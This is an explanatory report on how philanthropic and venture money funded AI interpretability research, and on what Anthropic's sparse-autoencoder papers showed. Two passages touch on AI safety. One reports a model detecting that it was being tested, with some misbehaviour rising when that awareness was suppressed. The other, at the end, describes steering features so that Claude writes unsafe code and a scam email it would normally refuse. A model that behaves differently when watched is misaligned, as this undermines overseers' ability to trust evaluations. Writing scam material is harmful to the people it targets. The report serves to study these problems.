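# Venture capital and philanthropic funding for AI interpretability after Anthropic's dictionary-learning results

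## Interpretability and the kinds of money that pay for it

Interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from what happens inside it. In October 2023, when the field was still small, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) described how researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had extracted human-readable concepts from a very small language model. Their method, dictionary learning, expresses the numbers inside a network as sums of a few items from a long learned list. In May 2024 Anthropic announced that the same method had found millions of concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in public use.

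After Anthropic published its dictionary-learning results, both investors and donors funded interpretability work. Goodfire, a start-up that builds interpretability tools, raised $50 million from investors including Anthropic less than a year after its founding, according to Longterm Wiki. In early 2026 investors valued the company at $1.25 billion. By November 2026, OpenAI had looked into buying it for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Donations funded the opening of Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, and foundations invited proposals for interpretability research.

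According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a lay history of the field, tens of millions of dollars went into the field after the 2023 results. But by 2024 and 2025, researchers were finding that concepts that had looked clear were vague, and that the new maps of these concepts generally did no better than simpler methods at practical jobs such as lie detection. Funders may have been betting on Anthropic's results, its name, or something that depended on neither.

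### Activations, neurons and superposition

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. A sentence enters as numbers, each layer multiplies them by stored weights and adds up the products, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next word. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as one output of such a multiply-and-add step, and its activation as its value for a given input. The small model that Bricken and colleagues studied had a layer of 512 neurons, so each word or piece of a word produced a list of 512 activations there. These are the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional space, which researchers call activation space.

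Anyone who has the model on a computer can read every number on that list, but nobody chose what the numbers mean. Training adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions, and the neurons end up doing whatever helps.

Researchers can interpret some neurons individually by noting what activates each one. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes neurons in InceptionV1, an older image-recognition network, that plainly detect curves. But another InceptionV1 neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and Bricken and colleagues found one in their language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web-server requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and an observer learns very little from seeing one fire.

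The leading explanation in 2023 was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Each concept has its own direction in activation space, called a feature, which is a particular combination of neuron activations. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate the idea with three colours and two neurons. Red is the point (1, 0), where the first neuron's activation is 1 and the second's is 0. Green is (−0.5, 0.87) and blue is (−0.5, −0.87). Drawn as arrows, the three colours are 120 degrees apart, the widest spacing possible in a plane. One measures how much red a point contains by how far it lies along the red arrow, which means multiplying the two sets of coordinates pairwise, adding the products, and discarding a negative result as noise.

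| Colours present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Red reading | Green reading | Blue reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Blue | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Red and green | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither neuron means much alone, since a value of −0.5 on the first could come from green or blue. Together they identify any single colour. They also identify any pair, though each colour in the pair registers at half strength. When all three colours are fully on, the activations cancel, so white gives the same values as black. Less extreme mixtures can also be confused. For example, a dark red and a salmon pink both give (0.33, 0). The packing therefore works only if few concepts are present at once, which researchers call sparsity. Language plausibly meets this condition, since any given concept, such as Korean or web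 servers, is absent from most sentences.

Two neurons gain only one extra concept this way. The gain is far larger in a big network, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues also tested whether training produces such packing on its own. They gave tiny networks five artificial features of unequal importance and only two dimensions to represent them. When the features were often present, the network represented only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it represented four, arranged in opposite pairs, and at 90 percent it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. This clearly demonstrates that superposition can happen in toy networks trained on made-up data, but Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what carries over to real ones.

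A neuron can also be polysemantic without any superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations, each followed by its own word. If the neuron fires for only one situation, the model predicts that word perfectly but otherwise has to guess among three, for an average error (cross-entropy) of about 0.8. If it fires for two unrelated situations, the model always guesses between two words, and the error falls to about 0.7, so training favors the polysemantic neuron.

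By late 2026 superposition was in dispute, and the best-known attack on it came from Goodfire. In October Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field, Cammarata included, had misread its founding examples. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimated that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job, but conceded that the figure depends on the threshold for what counts as one job. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what makes them fire, and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of sampled cases or fewer. Earlier in the year, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had found in *Language Model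 Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model as compactly as the features that dictionary learning yields. Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann, who co-wrote that paper, founded Transluce. The best-known company and the best-known nonprofit to get money after Anthropic's papers have therefore both since made a case for neurons, the units that dictionary learning was meant to replace.

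Not everyone accepts this shift. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each word to leave their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number, and the biggest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. These findings are compatible, because single neurons may be readable even if each prediction draws on too many of them for a person to follow. Superposition was the working theory when the funding arrived, and it remains unsettled.

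### Why people worried about safety want to look inside

In 2024, Anthropic based its safety case for interpretability on the fact that it is not clear why a model gives one response and not another. Developers can test a model's behaviour only on the inputs they think of. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) cites an earlier statement of the aim, in which Anthropic researchers compared the work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. The researchers hoped this would explain known safety problems, reveal new ones, and perhaps let people anticipate problems in future models.

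A model may behave well in a test because it has detected that it is being tested. Anthropic recently checked its Mythos model for this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to detect one chosen property. According to Astral Codex Ten, the probe found signs of test awareness in between 8 and 17 percent of cases, and some kinds of misbehaviour rose modestly when Anthropic suppressed the corresponding activations. Transcripts of the model's answers would not have revealed this. However, the finding came from a probe rather than from dictionary learning. The safety argument supports looking inside models by any method that works, so a funder can accept it and still doubt dictionary learning.

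### Who pays, and what they want for it

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) promises that the work will bring greater assurance about how AI systems behave and scientific insight into intelligence. Its author list gives a fair picture of who was paying for the research. The list includes staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, academics at MIT, Harvard and Northeastern, researchers at nonprofits such as EleutherAI and FAR AI, and one researcher from a start-up, Leap Laboratories.

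A laboratory's own budget is the least visible of these sources. The company pays for salaries and computing out of revenue and investors' money, and outsiders seldom learn how much. Anthropic says only that it has made "a significant investment" in interpretability since its founding, because it believes that understanding models will help make them safer. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects a commercial advantage as well, in industries where customers will pay for an explanation of a decision. A laboratory also has access to the activations of its own unreleased models, which no grant can buy, while outsiders mostly work on models whose weights are public.

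Venture capital firms raise funds from pension schemes, endowments and wealthy families, usually for about ten years, and use them to buy shares in young companies. The first sale is usually the seed round, often before the company has much to sell. Series A and Series B follow, at higher share prices if the company does well. If an investor pays $10 million for a fifth of a company, the company is valued at $50 million but has received only $10 million. Goodfire's $1.25 billion is a valuation of this kind, not the amount investors paid. Investors may get their money back when another company buys the start-up or when it lists on a stock exchange.

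Most start-ups return little, so a few large wins have to pay for the rest. Suppose a fund puts $5 million into each of twenty companies. Fifteen fail, four return what the fund put in, and one returns sixty times its stake. The fund has turned $100 million into $320 million, but without the winner it would have lost $80 million. An investor can therefore sensibly back a company that will probably fail. This makes a venture round weak evidence that anybody believed the underlying science was right, because a one-in-ten chance may have been enough if the market looked big.

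A philanthropic grant gives the funder no shares and does not have to be repaid. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Its programme staff read applications, consult outside experts and judge how much good the work is likely to do. Sometimes it publishes a request for proposals on specific subjects. Because no later buyer puts a price on the result, the main check on a grant is the decision whether to renew it, which a handful of people make. Grantmakers can fund work that nobody could sell, such as a failed replication.

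Public research money comes from agencies such as the US National Science Foundation, which ask panels of scientists to rank proposals. These agencies want to produce published knowledge and trained researchers. Their process commonly takes many months, a long time in this field.

The categories overlap. Anthropic, an AI laboratory, acted as a venture investor when it bought a stake in Goodfire. Longterm Wiki describes the purchase as Anthropic's first direct investment in another company.

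### Betting on evidence and betting on prestige

A funder bets on evidence when it pays for work because published results make success more likely, and would pay less if those results failed. If it pays because of who did or endorsed the work, regardless of the results, it is betting on prestige. Outsiders can rarely tell which bet a funder made, because they rarely know what it would have done if the results had been bad.

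A good reputation is also some evidence of quality. Suppose that eight in ten results from one laboratory hold up, compared with four in ten from the average newcomer. A funder who cannot check the mathematics has good reason to prefer the laboratory. Longterm Wiki quotes Amodei calling interpretability "among the best bets" for making networks understandable. He had seen Anthropic's internal results, which most investors had not, so his remark was informative. He also headed a company that held shares in Goodfire. An investor who found the remark persuasive might have been responding to the information, to Amodei's name, or to both, and probably could not have said how much each mattered.

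Funders' reactions to direct evidence are the only way to tell those who used Anthropic's name as a stand-in for evidence from those who were betting on the name itself. If independent tests go badly, the first group should grow more cautious, while the second has no reason to. This sign is imperfect because investors negotiate rounds months before they announce them and grants run for years, so money that arrives after a bad result may have been committed before it. A company can also drop a weak method and keep its staff, so backers who stay may be betting on the people.

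Or they may be betting on demand. In the summer of 2026, according to The Information, OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times while OpenAI's staff scrambled to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. A customer in that position needs somebody who might be able to find out what went wrong, even if it doesn't believe in dictionary learning or care what Anthropic thinks of it.

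## Who paid for interpretability before October 2023

Two years before Anthropic published its first dictionary-learning paper, Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, invited researchers to study what happens inside neural networks. Its October 2021 call was for projects on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems that are more capable than their designers but still try to do what the designers intended. Interpretability was one of four subjects, alongside measuring risks, improving human feedback and making models truthful. Anyone could apply, by 10 January 2022, for up to $1 million over at most two years. Applicants had to explain how their project would reduce the chance of people losing control of AI, and Open Philanthropy warned that it would examine those explanations critically.

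### What Chris Olah asked for

Chris Olah wrote the interpretability part of Open Philanthropy's call for proposals, according to *Interpretability* (2021), which Bergal and Beckstead posted on the funder's behalf. Olah had co-founded Anthropic earlier that year and went on to lead its interpretability research.

Olah argued that testing finds only the problems developers anticipate. To catch the rest, he wanted researchers to reverse engineer trained networks into algorithms that people could read like ordinary code. He cited CLIP, a model that handles images and text, as small-scale evidence that this could reveal surprises. Researchers had found neurons in it for topics including religion, pregnancy and mental health, and one for Asian culture that made the phrase "I feel pressured" more likely.

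Olah preferred explaining a small part of a model rigorously to explaining the whole loosely. He wanted methods that worked on standard networks, could reveal algorithms nobody had guessed, and would not need explosively more effort as models grew. He acknowledged that this was far off. The largest circuit anyone had reverse engineered had about 50,000 parameters (the stored weights of a network), while GPT-3, a leading language model of the time, had about 175 billion. The best-understood network was the image-recognition model InceptionV1, with about 30 percent of its neurons understood. He wrote that fully understanding one modern network "might make society much more willing to invest" in reverse engineering.

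One of Olah's headings was "Resolving Polysemanticity". If an auditor finds a "female" neuron that excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron, that looks like bias. But if a "wheel/female/tree" neuron excites a "car/nurse/waterfall" neuron, the auditor can't tell what the connection means. Olah suggested superposition as a possible cause and asked whether researchers could "unfold" a network into a larger version whose neurons each had one meaning. Dictionary learning attempts roughly that. A major funder had therefore listed the problem in 2021, two years before Anthropic's paper addressed it, so a later grant for work on superposition may not have been a response to the paper.

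In a comment under the post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said he was also "very excited" about this kind of work, especially work on small parts of models without too much concern for scale. But Open Philanthropy was particularly keen on proposals for scaling up.

Olah had considerable influence because he defined the subject for the funder, but Bergal and Beckstead ran the call, and there is no sign that he chose the winners. Open Philanthropy had a minor earlier connection to him, having put $25,000 towards a prize for clear explanations of machine learning that he also helped fund. According to Longterm Wiki's *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning — General Support*, reducing AI risk was not a major reason for the grant, and the funder thought there was a 60 percent chance that the prize would run equally well without the grant.

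### What the philanthropists paid for

Open Philanthropy made the awards in April 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* originally put the total at $14,459,002, for all the subjects in the call. By May 2025 the figure had risen to $16,604,737, according to Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*. (Good Ventures is the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and has supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money.) The current list names six recipients for interpretability, all at universities:

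- David Bau (Northeastern)
- Eugene Belilovsky (Concordia)
- Ruth Fong (Princeton)
- Surya Ganguli (Stanford)
- Roger Grosse (Toronto)
- Yonatan Belinkov (Technion)

Ganguli and Belinkov were not on the original list. Open Philanthropy had added Ganguli by March 2024, when the total was $15,700,072, and added Belinkov later. The award date on the page has stayed April 2022, so the newest total may include money that Open Philanthropy committed after Anthropic's papers. The original total is therefore a safer baseline. Neither version divides the money by subject. About a quarter of the named recipients worked on interpretability, and if everyone got an equal share, that group received about $3.6 million.

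Open Philanthropy also made individual grants. The largest was $562,128 to Northeastern University in November 2022 for two years of Bau's research on language models. In September 2023 Open Philanthropy made a grant for Sam Marks, a postdoctoral researcher in Bau's laboratory. Its *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* lists that grant at $116,072. Open Philanthropy also gave $70,000 to Neel Nanda, then an independent researcher. In December 2022 it gave FAR AI, a nonprofit, $50,000 for interpretability research with Alex Tamkin, an Open Philanthropy fellow. It then gave FAR AI $100,000 for Tamkin to try to design a more interpretable alternative to the transformer, the architecture behind the leading language models. Including $230,000 for a start-up called Leap Labs, these grants total about $1.1 million.

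The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller pool of donations, mostly supported individuals at the start of their careers. The report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists 327 grants over sixteen months, worth about $13 million. Darryl Wright received $150,000 in March 2022 for two projects, one of which was to penalise networks for learning polysemantic neurons. Alexander Turner's team received $115,411 for work that included steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour by adding to its activations, and the fund approved another $220,000 for Turner himself. Smaller grants included $16,300 for Joshua Reiners to look for the most interpretable directions in a small language model. Longterm Wiki records $70,000, in April 2023, for Nathaniel Monson to study subjects including "resolving polysemanticity". Olah had used the same phrase as a heading, though it may simply have been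 common by then. Longterm Wiki also lists $35,000 for Sviatoslav Chalnev to do interpretability research and build open-source tools.

This fund was not fully independent of Open Philanthropy, which provided about 45 percent of its money in 2022. Its chair, Asya Bergal, also worked at Open Philanthropy and had helped to run the 2021 call. The fund was trying to become more independent by 2023, but for most of this period a handful of people could decide whether an interpretability researcher outside the big laboratories got funding.

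These funders were also paying for dictionary learning before Anthropic published anything on it. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* came out in September 2023, a few weeks before Anthropic's paper, and used the same basic tool, a small network called a sparse autoencoder that learns the list of features. The Long-Term Future Fund supported one of its authors, and an Open Philanthropy grant supported another. A third credited help from MATS, a mentoring programme for new safety researchers, to which the Long-Term Future Fund had given $316,000 in 2022. The fund had also given one of the authors, Hoagy Cunningham, a $20,000 stipend in October 2022. The funders seem to have backed promising people who later took up sparse autoencoders, rather than to have foreseen the method's value. Cunningham's stipend was for research on stopping networks from hiding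 information in representations that look interpretable.

Anthropic's earlier papers did influence at least one grant. The Longtermism Fund, which pools donations through the charity Giving What We Can, gave $110,000 to Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas at Harvard. Giving What We Can's *AI interpretability research at Harvard University* cites the toy-network study of superposition by Elhage and colleagues as "foundational". Wattenberg had worked on that study with Anthropic's researchers. It had not shown that anyone could undo superposition in a real network.

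Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, worked on interpretability too. Its main donors supported the organisation as a whole, so their money can't be counted as interpretability funding. The Long-Term Future Fund did pay $4,300 for two researchers to attend Redwood's interpretability training programme. Leaving Redwood's own budget out, the philanthropic baseline looks like this:

| Source of money | What the estimate includes | Approximate sum |
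|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's 2021 call | A quarter of the original total | $3.6 million |
| Open Philanthropy's individual grants | Six grants | $1.1 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Twenty grants, January 2022 to July 2023 | $1.3 million |
| Longtermism Fund | One grant | $0.1 million |

The rows total about $6 million in under two years. The first row is a guess, and the third includes some grants that only partly concerned interpretability. The true figure could be $4 million or $9 million, but $50 million would be surprising.

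The baseline also comes from a period when funding was unusually scarce. FTX, the crypto exchange founded by the large AI safety donor Sam Bankman-Fried, collapsed in November 2022. Bergal and colleagues raised their standards for grants at the end of that year because less money was available. Under the new standards, they would have turned down 28 percent of their earlier 2022 grants. By July 2023, the fund had less than $1 million in reserve, about a month's spending, and had put on hold roughly the bottom 40 percent of the grants it still considered worth making. Some of any later rise in funding could therefore be a recovery rather than a response to Anthropic's results.

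### Why they said yes

The Long-Term Future Fund is unusual in publishing its grantmakers' reasons, which show that it made some grants on evidence and others on reputation. Both it and Open Philanthropy funded Leap Labs, which Jessica Rumbelow founded to build interpretability tools that would work on any kind of model. Matthew Gray recommended the Long-Term Future Fund's $195,000 grant mainly because Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins had discovered strings, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", that made language models behave strangely. Gray liked that other people could easily verify such findings. Open Philanthropy gave $230,000 mainly on the recommendation of an outside technical adviser, according to its *Leap Labs Interpretability Research*. The adviser may well have looked at the same findings, but Open Philanthropy was relying on the adviser's judgement of them.

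Oliver Habryka, another of the fund's grantmakers, supported Turner despite disagreeing with much of his research direction. Habryka had thought Turner's approach would be fruitless, but it produced more insight than he expected, and he wanted to reward work that had shown him to be at least partly wrong. He was betting on evidence about the researcher, so he might sensibly have kept funding Turner even if one of Turner's methods had failed.

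Joseph Bloom received $50,000 on the basis of both his work and a reference. Thomas Larsen was happy with Bloom's first result, which traced circuits in a small model trained to act in a simple environment, and had a reference that placed Bloom among the top three participants in a training course. A mentor's record could also help an applicant. In July 2023 Arthur Conmy received $52,000 for six months of research with Nanda. ARM Fund's *Arthur Conmy* mentions Conmy's earlier papers and then Nanda's success with a previous student. None of these decisions depended on Anthropic's name. The sums were small enough that a grantmaker could read the applicant's work, call a referee and accept that some grants would produce nothing.

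### The private money

Venture investors had shown much less interest in interpretability as a business. The closest to an exception was Conjecture, a London start-up founded by Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour, which raised roughly $10 million in 2022. When it launched that April, it named Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross, Patrick and John Collison, Andrej Karpathy and Bankman-Fried among its backers (Conjecture, 2022). It had chosen to be a company so that it could grow quickly by selling products while its founders kept control.

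Interpretability was one of Conjecture's first three research directions. Conjecture based this work on Olah's and Bau's research, but planned to concentrate on findings that would carry over to models with billions of parameters. Olah's work was therefore influencing a venture-backed company as well as a philanthropic programme. But Conjecture's investors were buying a stake in a broad alignment laboratory that also planned to sell software, and late in 2022 it turned to building AI that reasons in human-like steps. Many of its interpretability researchers left, including Lee Sharkey, who had led some of the earliest work on using sparse autoencoders to undo superposition. Conjecture had been working on dictionary learning about a year before Anthropic's paper, but did not continue.

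Far more private money went to Anthropic, and interpretability was part of its pitch from the beginning. When it raised $124 million in May 2021, Anthropic (2021) said it would use the money to develop large AI systems that were "steerable, interpretable, and robust", and listed research on circuits among its team's past achievements. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a long-standing donor to AI safety, led the round. Moskovitz also invested, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021), so his fortune funded both Open Philanthropy's grants and the purchase of some of Anthropic's shares.

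In April 2022 Anthropic raised another $580 million, in a round led by Bankman-Fried, and reported progress in reverse engineering small language models. At least one journalist took interpretability to be the point of the investment. Hans (2022), in *$580M to Anyone Who Can Understand What Happens Inside Our Favorite AIs?*, presented opening the "black box" as part of the problem Anthropic was trying to solve. The emphasis was different a year later, when Spark Capital led a $450 million round whose investors included Google, Salesforce Ventures and Zoom Ventures. Orrick's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Research* (2023) gives the round's purposes as more products, more safety research and support for businesses using Claude. It doesn't use the word "interpretable", but that may mean nothing, since it is a short notice from a law firm that advised on the deal. Still, Claude was now on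 sale, so the new investors had an ordinary commercial reason to invest.

The three rounds total $1.15 billion, nearly 200 times the philanthropic estimate. Very little of that can count as investment in interpretability. Training large models is expensive, Anthropic did not say how much its interpretability team cost, and investors could not buy a stake in that team alone.

Leap Labs was closer to what Goodfire later became, a company devoted entirely to interpretability. Rumbelow planned to automate interpretability methods and sell applications of them to sustain long-term research, according to ARM Fund's *Jessica Rumbelow*. But the Long-Term Future Fund's seed funding and Open Philanthropy's contribution were both grants, totaling $425,000, and neither funder took shares.

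## What Anthropic's dictionary-learning papers showed, October 2023 to May 2024

Most of the evidence that dictionary learning works on language models appeared in less than a year. The first results, in September 2023, came from models far smaller than any commercial product. By June 2024 researchers had applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. These studies all used versions of the same tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE).

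### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers train an SAE on the activations of the model they want to understand. The SAE's first layer, the encoder, turns a list of activations into a sparse code, which is a usually much longer list of feature strengths, almost all of them zero. The second layer, the decoder, approximately rebuilds the original activations from this code. Researchers don't choose the features in advance, but work out what each one stands for afterwards by looking at the text that activates it.

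Call the list of activations x. For each feature i, the encoder has a set of weights wᵢ and a bias bᵢ, which is a fixed number to add. It computes the feature's strength as

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

This is the calculation that gave the colour readings, with a bias added and negative results set to zero. The decoder has a direction dᵢ for each feature. It adds up these directions in proportion to their strengths, starting from a fixed point b:

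x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Training adjusts the weights, biases and directions to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over millions or billions of examples:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the original and rebuilt activations. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the features, and researchers choose λ to set its weight. This version assumes that every direction has a length of one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues let the lengths vary and multiplied each strength in the penalty by the length of its direction. Otherwise, an SAE could lower the penalty by combining tiny strengths with very long directions.

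Suppose an SAE has learned the directions for the three colours packed into two neurons: red at (1, 0), green at (−0.5, 0.87) and blue at (−0.5, −0.87). The neurons' activations are 0.9 and 0.1. If the encoder uses the same directions as its weights, with no biases, it computes 0.9 for red, −0.36 for green and −0.54 for blue. The negative values become zero, so only red is active, and the decoder rebuilds the activations as (0.9, 0). The second activation is off by 0.1, so the squared error is 0.01. The table compares this code with two others that a different encoder could produce, with λ set to 0.2.

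| Active features | Rebuilt activations | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red 0.9 | (0.9, 0) | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Red 0.957, green 0.115 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| Red 0.8 | (0.8, 0) | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

The perfect reconstruction has the highest loss because the penalty for using green outweighs the small gain in accuracy. If λ were 0.02, the perfect reconstruction would have the lowest loss of the three. So the number of concepts an SAE finds in an activation depends partly on λ, which researchers choose.

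The last row shows a known flaw called shrinkage. The SAE gets a lower loss by understating red, at 0.8, than by measuring it accurately, at 0.9. Templeton and colleagues believed that shrinkage significantly harmed their results.

### The first results, on small models

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on two open models with about 70 million and 410 million parameters. A training run took less than an hour on a single graphics processor, so people outside the big laboratories could afford this research.

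To measure whether the features made sense, the researchers asked GPT-4 to read passages that activated a feature and describe what the passages had in common. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict how active the feature would be on other passages. The feature's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. On average, SAE features scored higher than neurons and than directions from older statistical methods, but this advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the last. The scores were also often modest. The first five features in one layer, listed without selection, scored between −0.11 and 0.57.

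Cunningham and colleagues then checked whether the features affected the model's output. Removing a feature for apostrophes, for example, mainly made the model less likely to predict an "s" next, as expected. However, the SAEs lost a lot of information. Replacing one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction raised the smaller model's perplexity from 25 to 40, which is roughly like going from choosing among 25 equally likely words to choosing among 40. The researchers also varied the weight of the penalty and found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, with no obvious best setting. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to divide activations into features.

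A few weeks later, Bricken and colleagues studied a simpler model in much greater depth. It had only one layer of the usual kind, and they trained their SAEs on 8 billion examples of its activations. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 features, one for every neuron, to 131,072. Most of their analysis concerned one with 4,096 features, of which 168 never became active and another 292 did so on less than one token in a million. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

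The main comparison between features and neurons relied on human judgement. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. Many neurons seem to have one meaning if a rater looks only at the text that activates them most strongly, so Jermyn saw examples from across the whole range of activation strengths. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. The researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable, while a 0 meant that Jermyn couldn't even guess what a neuron represented. Relying on one rater from the team that invented the method is not ideal, but ordinary bias in a blinded test would not easily explain such a large gap.

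Bricken and colleagues also examined a few features closely, choosing ones that were easy to check. One responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13 percent of the tokens in the data but 81 percent of the tokens that activated the feature and 98 percent of those that activated it strongly. No single neuron responded specifically to Arabic script. The neuron most similar to the feature responded to a mixture of languages other than English. The researchers also trained a second copy of the model from a different random starting point and found a nearly identical Arabic feature in it, with a correlation of 0.91.

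A feature could still be a pattern in the text that the model never uses, so Bricken and colleagues ran causal tests. When they deleted the Arabic feature, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. They also gave the model the numbers from one to ten and held the feature at its highest observed value, and the model generated text that fitted the feature instead of continuing to count. These tests are strong evidence that the model uses the feature, because SAE training uses only one layer's activations, not what the model does with them afterwards.

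In another check, the researchers randomly shuffled the model's weights and trained an SAE on the result. The SAE produced many features for single words, but they could make little sense of the others. This suggests that the richer features in the original model came from something it had learned.

It was harder to tell whether the features explained most of the layer. Replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction preserved 79 percent of its contribution to the model's predictions, or 94.5 percent with the largest dictionary. Bricken and colleagues advised taking these numbers with "a significant grain of salt", partly because some of the features responsible might not be interpretable.

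### Scaling up to Claude 3 Sonnet

The obvious worry about the October paper was that the method would be too expensive, or simply fail, on a model that people actually used. In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues reported that it worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time. They took activations from halfway through the model, from what researchers call the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. They trained three dictionaries:

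| Features in the dictionary | Share that were dead | Living features | Features for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 11 |

Nearly two thirds of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never became active on a sample of 10 million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65 percent of the variation in the activations. The last column shows feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides one broad concept into several narrower ones. The features therefore depend partly on the dictionary size chosen and are not a fixed inventory of the model's concepts.

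The features were much more sophisticated than those in the one-layer model. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Chinese, Russian and Greek, and to photographs of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the SAE only on text. Another responded to mistakes in computer code. It became active when a program divided by zero and when code in any of three programming languages contained "rihgt" instead of "right", but not when the same misspelling appeared in an English sentence.

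Steering gave the most striking evidence that these descriptions were right. When Templeton and colleagues set the code-error feature to a high value, Claude responded to a correct program with an invented error message. When they set it to a strongly negative value, Claude responded to a faulty program with the output the program would have produced without the fault. Raising the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its usual maximum made Claude describe itself as the bridge.

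Features also showed some intermediate steps in Claude's reasoning. Templeton and colleagues had it complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The five features that contributed most to the answer, Sacramento, were for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active, so someone reading through the most active features would probably have missed it. The researchers found it by switching features off and measuring the effect on the answer. They acknowledged that the example was somewhat cherry-picked and that other prompts had not given such clear results.

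Random samples give a better picture of the typical feature. For 82 percent of sampled features, no neuron in an earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3, so most features were not just copies of individual neurons. Claude 3 Opus, a larger Anthropic model, wrote descriptions of 100 random features and 100 random neurons and used them to predict activations. Its predictions were significantly better for the features. These results looked like solid support for the method at the time. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) later cast doubt on automated scores, and researchers have since returned to studying neurons.

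The dictionaries were also far from complete. Claude could name every London borough, but even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60 percent of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended largely on how often it appeared in the training text. Templeton and colleagues estimated that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion living features. The SAEs' loss fell predictably as the researchers used more computing power, which suggests that more funding could bring progress. But they thought finding all the features in every layer with current methods would take much more computing power than training Claude had, which they called untenable.

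A more basic problem is that the training loss rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity, but researchers want features that correctly explain the model. They have no known correct features to compare against, so a dictionary can achieve a lower loss without explaining the model any better.

### The features related to safety

In the part of the May paper most relevant to AI safety, Templeton and colleagues surveyed features connected with harmful behaviour, including features for security flaws in code, flattery, secrecy, manipulation, biological weapons and AI systems that improve themselves. Steering changed Claude's behaviour in the expected direction. When they set the feature for unsafe code to five times its maximum, Claude wrote a program with a classic memory error. Setting the feature for scam emails to ten times its maximum made Claude write a message asking for $1,000,000,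 which it would normally have refused to write.

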